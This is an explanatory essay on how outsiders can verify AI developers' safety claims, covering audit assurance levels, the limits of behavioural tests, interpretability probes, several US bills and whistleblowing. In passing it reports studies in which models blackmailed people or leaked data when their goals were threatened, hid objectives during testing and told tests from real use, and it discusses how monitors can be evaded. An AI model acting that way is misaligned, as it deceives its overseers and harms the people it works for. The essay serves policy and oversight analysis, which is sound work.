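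The next step up is a document review, in which the auditor reads Tarn's monitoring policy. If the policy exempts training runs, that is enough to refute the word "all" in Tarn's statement. A policy without exemptions would show what Tarn intended to do, but not that Tarn did it.

With interviews and logs, the auditor can compare the policy with practice. For example, an engineer explains what happens when an alert arrives at 3 a.m., and the auditor checks that account against the log of the last such alert. This works only if Tarn kept records. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, because the industry moves fast and staff work on several projects at once.

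An auditor with deep access can also test the monitoring directly, for example by making a model attempt something forbidden and seeing whether anyone notices. They can examine systems the public never sees, switch off safeguards, and ask for more records when an answer looks odd.

Technical attestation uses hardware or cryptography to prove that a stated process ran. In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a description of the software it is running. A checker can verify the signature, and altered software would produce a different description. In a cryptographic log, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch that a checker can detect. If Tarn gives an outsider the latest hash every evening, it can't later rewrite that day's log without the outsider being able to tell.

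Attestation could prove that Tarn's monitoring program ran on a particular chip all night, but not that the program was good at spotting trouble or that Tarn had no unmonitored chips elsewhere. To find unmonitored chips, the auditor needs compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company had with the uses it reports. Attestation technology is also young. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used secure areas of chips to protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but the trial covered only small systems that were not in production.

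### Four levels of assurance

Readers can easily read too much into an audit report that doesn't say how thoroughly the auditor investigated. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels. The costs in the table below are rough estimates, and the last column applies the levels to the statements above.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | Strongest statement it could support |
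|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, control over some safeguards, a few internal documents | "In three weeks of testing, we found no sign that this system can help a beginner make a biological weapon" |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, interviews, past incidents | "The company ran its danger tests as described and monitored the sessions we sampled" |
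| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including the models' internal workings and full computing records | "The company monitors all its major internal models" |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus hardware attestation and surprise inspections | The same statement, even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor |

A level 1 audit could also support a company's claimed refusal rate for one product. A benchmark score needs no audit. Checking the retention promise requires something like level 2 access to the company's storage. The scheme focuses on safety and security, so a clinic might do better with a privacy auditor.

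Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, though they thought large investments might make both possible during 2027.

These recommendations don't fully cover the monitoring claim. A level 2 auditor assumes that the samples are representative and can't detect a system the company has hidden, so the audit can't confirm that the company monitors all its systems. Until level 3 exists, a company that wants an auditor to confirm its monitoring should make a narrower claim, such as "we monitor the 14 models on this list".

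The proposal also describes how an accurate audit can still give a wrong picture of the company. An auditor may approve the flagship product while an internal model with wider permissions is never examined. The company may add a new tool the week after the audit. Its public product may have excellent security while the servers that store the model's weights do not. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to list their assumptions and expire when any of them stops being true.

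### Whether tests can prove an absence

Statements that a model *lacks* something dangerous raise a harder problem than access. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argued in May that the usual tests can't support some of these statements, however well testers run them. The argument has four steps:

1. Laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't slip out of control.
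2. Most of the available evidence is behavioural: testers give the model tasks and record what it does.
3. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none.
4. A clean record therefore can't show that the objective is absent.

The third step is plausible. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers blackmailed people or leaked data when their goals were threatened, and could tell tests from real use.

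But the conclusion depends on how well a model hides. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one would always pass the test. If a model with one would also always pass, a clean result leaves the estimate at 10%, exactly as the argument implies. If it would give itself away half the time, a clean result lowers the estimate to:

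(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 5%

A behavioural test can be useful evidence without being proof. But nobody knows the right figure for a new model, and hidden behaviour may be harder to detect in a more capable model.

The argument is weaker for dangerous abilities than for hidden objectives. Testers can make abilities harder to hide by giving a model better tools, retraining it to cooperate and comparing its results with those of similar models, though they may still miss something. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower statements, such as a stated limit on bias or a claim that a model *has* an ability.

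Seth and Sankarapu's first step also overstates what some laws demand. They rate California's SB 53 among the laws with the widest gap between the claims it leads developers to make and what outsiders can verify. But SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their frameworks and assessments, and a developer could comply by admitting that it can't rule out hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu do distinguish what a law accepts from what a verifier can establish, and they concede that their ratings depend partly on judgment. They checked only four of the 21 laws and policies in their inventory against the original text.

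#### Looking inside the model

One proposed remedy is for developers to add evidence from the model's internal workings, voluntarily at first, before any law requires it. For a claim that a model refuses to help with biological weapons, the developer would supply a linear probe, activation patching results, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. A linear probe is a simple program that reads the model's internal activity and predicts, for example, whether a request is dangerous. Activation patching changes parts of that activity to see which ones the refusals depend on. The comparison shows whether safety training produced the mechanism behind the refusals. An independent verifier would repeat all three tests in a secure computing environment and publish the result even if the claim failed.

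Probes have done well in experiments. Seth and Sankarapu cite one study in which they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Even at those rates, most alarms could be false if deception is rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100,000 responses contain 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches at least 95. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so about 9% of its alarms are correct. A probe can also learn the wrong signal, or a developer can train a model to satisfy it. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is the risk of replacing one kind of weak assurance with another. They think secure environments can handle probes on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but can't yet run the full set of checks on the largest models.

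The argument therefore holds in a narrower form. No current test can verify that a model has no hidden objectives, so an auditor who signs an unqualified statement to that effect is guessing. An auditor can honestly sign a statement about which tests the model passed, who designed them, and how likely a model concealing such objectives would have been to fail them.

### Who should do the checking

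#### Companies, with liability for false statements

On one view, self-reports are enough if the law punishes false ones. The company knows its own systems best and can correct errors at the lowest cost. If it has to pay for the harm its false statements cause, it will check them without a regulator telling it how. No outsider sees its trade secrets, and small developers don't have to buy audits. When something goes wrong, a court can order the company to hand over messages that no auditor would have asked for, as happened in the case over Meta's use of pirated books.

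California came close to this position in SB 53, which relies on disclosure, incident reports and penalties. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have added safety determinations by third parties, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Some companies also dislike mandatory audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry pushback against the "aggressive auditing regime" in a draft federal bill. But a company can object to one set of audit rules without believing that liability is sufficient.

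Liability is a better check on claims about benchmark scores than on claims about internal controls, because outsiders are far more likely to catch a false score. Liability also comes after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company owns.

#### Independent auditors

Brundage and colleagues want outside experts to examine confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, much as financial auditors do. The public then learns whether a safeguard works without learning how to defeat it. The Illinois legislature adopted the same idea in SB 315, which requires third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

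The most detailed federal version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. It has two kinds of check:

| | Compliance audit | Assessment by a licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
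| How often | Every year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| What it asks | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's safeguards good enough? |

A company can follow its framework perfectly even if the framework requires little, so checking compliance alone would miss that weakness. Checking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk would catch it, but that standard is vague enough that two competent, honest verifiers could disagree.

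The bill is a long way from becoming law. The House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees cleared over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Anthropic has circulated a looser draft of its own, which leaked in October. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence or minimum standards, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, who expects auditors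 to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Bullock's objection also applies to FRONTIER, though less strongly. The bill bars payment that depends on results, forbids the developer and its compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and requires licensed verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so it can respond to a harsh report by hiring a different auditor the next year without breaking these rules.

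The developer can also limit what the auditor examines, as OpenAI did when it commissioned a review of the Hugging Face breach that excluded the escape in May. FRONTIER requires licensed verifiers to describe any material limit on their access. At level 3 and above, Brundage and colleagues go further and want someone other than the company to fund the audit, and they want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. A regulator could achieve much of this by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

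Cost is a weaker objection for the biggest developers. A developer that just meets FRONTIER's upper spending threshold spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a $5 million audit would add about 0.15%. If a catastrophe would do $1 billion of damage, a $1 million audit pays for itself if it lowers the chance of one by more than a tenth of a percentage point. For Tarn, even a level 1 audit might cost more than a small product earns. This difference supports the sponsors' decision, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), to make the duties depend on a developer's size.

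Outside verification can put trade secrets at risk, but other industries manage this risk. When one company considers buying another, a small team can study confidential files in a sealed environment and keep the contents from colleagues who might misuse them. FRONTIER lets developers restrict compliance auditors' note-taking and require them to work on the premises. These rules protect secrets, but an auditor without notes can't easily defend a finding that the company disputes.

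The shortage of experts is harder to solve. FRONTIER lets verifiers subcontract specialist work and delays the assessment duty until a year after the first verifier able to take on a client is licensed. It also asks GAO to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent. A rushed programme could produce many certificates from people who don't know what to look for, which may be worse than having none if customers then stop asking questions.

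FRONTIER also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim who suffered serious physical injury, or a dead victim's representative, proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms could afford to assess a model whose failure might cost billions. But this protection also covers carelessness, which the bill addresses through licensing instead of lawsuits. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to be too risky, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

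#### A public authority

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers of the most powerful models submit them to an Energy Department programme for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would cover loss of control, weapons and "scheming behavior", which includes a model hiding its true capabilities. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* notes that the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

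The case for government testing is strongest for catastrophic risks. A government tester doesn't depend on the developer for future business, can demand access by law, and may have classified information about weapons that a private auditor can't see. It can also stop a release that a private auditor could only object to.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensed private verifiers instead because "the tests don't exist yet". The idea is presumably that competing verifiers would develop better methods than a single agency. That is plausible, but without tests, the agency would also find it hard to tell a good verifier from a bad one. A government can also misuse the power to block a product. Hashim attributes Anthropic's caution to its treatment by "a capricious executive branch".

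Under FRONTIER, one of the two 2026 proposals, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the courts would review a final order afterwards. Under the other, Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to persuade a federal court. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the draft's threshold uses the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage as SB 53 but also requires the risk to be imminent. Anthropic has said it will revise part of the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

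FRONTIER's mix of private verifiers and public authority suits the two most dangerous statements in the first table better than any single approach. The private verifiers do work that the government doesn't have the staff for, and the public authority decides who may verify and whether a model has to be stopped. The main weakness is that the developer still picks the verifier. Using this system for benchmark scores and most refusal claims would waste scarce experts.

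### Whistleblowers

Auditors test the statements they think to check. If Tarn's staff secretly copy customers' letters to a laptop for a weekend experiment, no audit plan will include that laptop, but several employees will know about it.

A false statement is more likely to be reported if more people know it is false. If each employee independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64% if 20 people know and only 14% if three do. Protection from dismissal might raise each person's chance to 10%, which would nearly double the chance of a report from the group of three, to 27%. Real colleagues influence each other, so fear may keep a whole team silent, and one resignation may lead to several reports.

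Whistleblowers can't report what nobody has noticed, such as the training mistakes that OpenAI found only with an automated search. They can also be wrong or hold a grudge. Their reports are therefore best treated as reasons to investigate. If a report identifies where the evidence is, such as on a particular laptop, an auditor can check the claim in an afternoon.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June 2026 draft that preceded FRONTIER, listed whistleblower protections in its table of contents. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) places them in section 113. FRONTIER, the July bill, has no such section. It would let any member of the public, presumably including employees, report a critical safety incident confidentially, but it doesn't forbid companies from punishing employees who do so. State protections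 like those in SB 53 might survive, because the bill overrides state rules only on transparency, auditing and incident reporting by developers. Brundage and colleagues would go further and pay whistleblowers, for example an employee who reveals computing power that the company has hidden from its auditors.

### Rewriting a vague assurance

Suppose Tarn writes on its website, "We rigorously monitor our internal AI systems." No observation could refute that. The version below has six parts, and a checker could find any of them false. The auditor, Hallam, is also fictional.

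| Part | Tarn's new wording | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "This statement covers every session in which an unreleased Tarn model could run code or reach the internet, including training and testing." | A session of this kind missing from Tarn's count |
| Date | "It covers 1 July to 30 September 2026." | Figures from another period |
| Measure | "Our monitor reviewed 40,672 of 41,000 sessions within ten minutes. Outside testers staged 200 forbidden actions, and it flagged 171." | Logs or test records with different totals |
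| Evidence kept | "We keep the logs, alerts and staff replies for five years. An outside custodian receives a hash of each day's log." | A missing day, or a log that doesn't match its hash |
| Checker | "Hallam compared the logs with our computing bills and interviewed 12 staff. Our insurer chose and paid Hallam." | A payment from Tarn to Hallam, or an interview that never took place |
| Duty to correct | "If we learn that any of this is wrong, we will publish a correction and email every customer within seven days." | A message describing an error, and no correction a week later |

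The new wording is less flattering because it includes the 328 sessions the monitor failed to review in time and the 29 of 200 staged actions it missed. Based on those 200 trials, the true detection rate for actions like these is probably between 80% and 90%. A clinic can decide whether that rate is good enough, which it couldn't do from the word "rigorously".

Comparing Tarn's computing bills with its log tests whether the log covers every session. If Tarn paid for far more computing than the logged sessions could have used, Hallam would know to look for sessions outside the log. The insurer is a better client than Tarn because the insurer loses money if a lax audit misses a serious problem. The staff who run the monitor must not know when the testers will act, or they could watch more closely that day.

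Tarn has to collect the evidence as events happen. Germer (2026) criticizes FRONTIER on this point in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. People reconstructing events after a complaint would already know which answer would help them.

Tarn should also publish the statement in a form that software can compare with earlier versions. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard, versioned files of this kind for information about bias, energy use and data sources. With such a file, a customer could see at once that the scope had shrunk from "every session" to "most sessions".

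The seven-day limit for corrections has a precedent in FRONTIER, which would give a licensed verifier seven days to report that something a developer had told the government was no longer accurate. Tarn's seven days should start when an employee first sends a message correctly describing the error, so that a manager can't delay the correction by declining to read the message.
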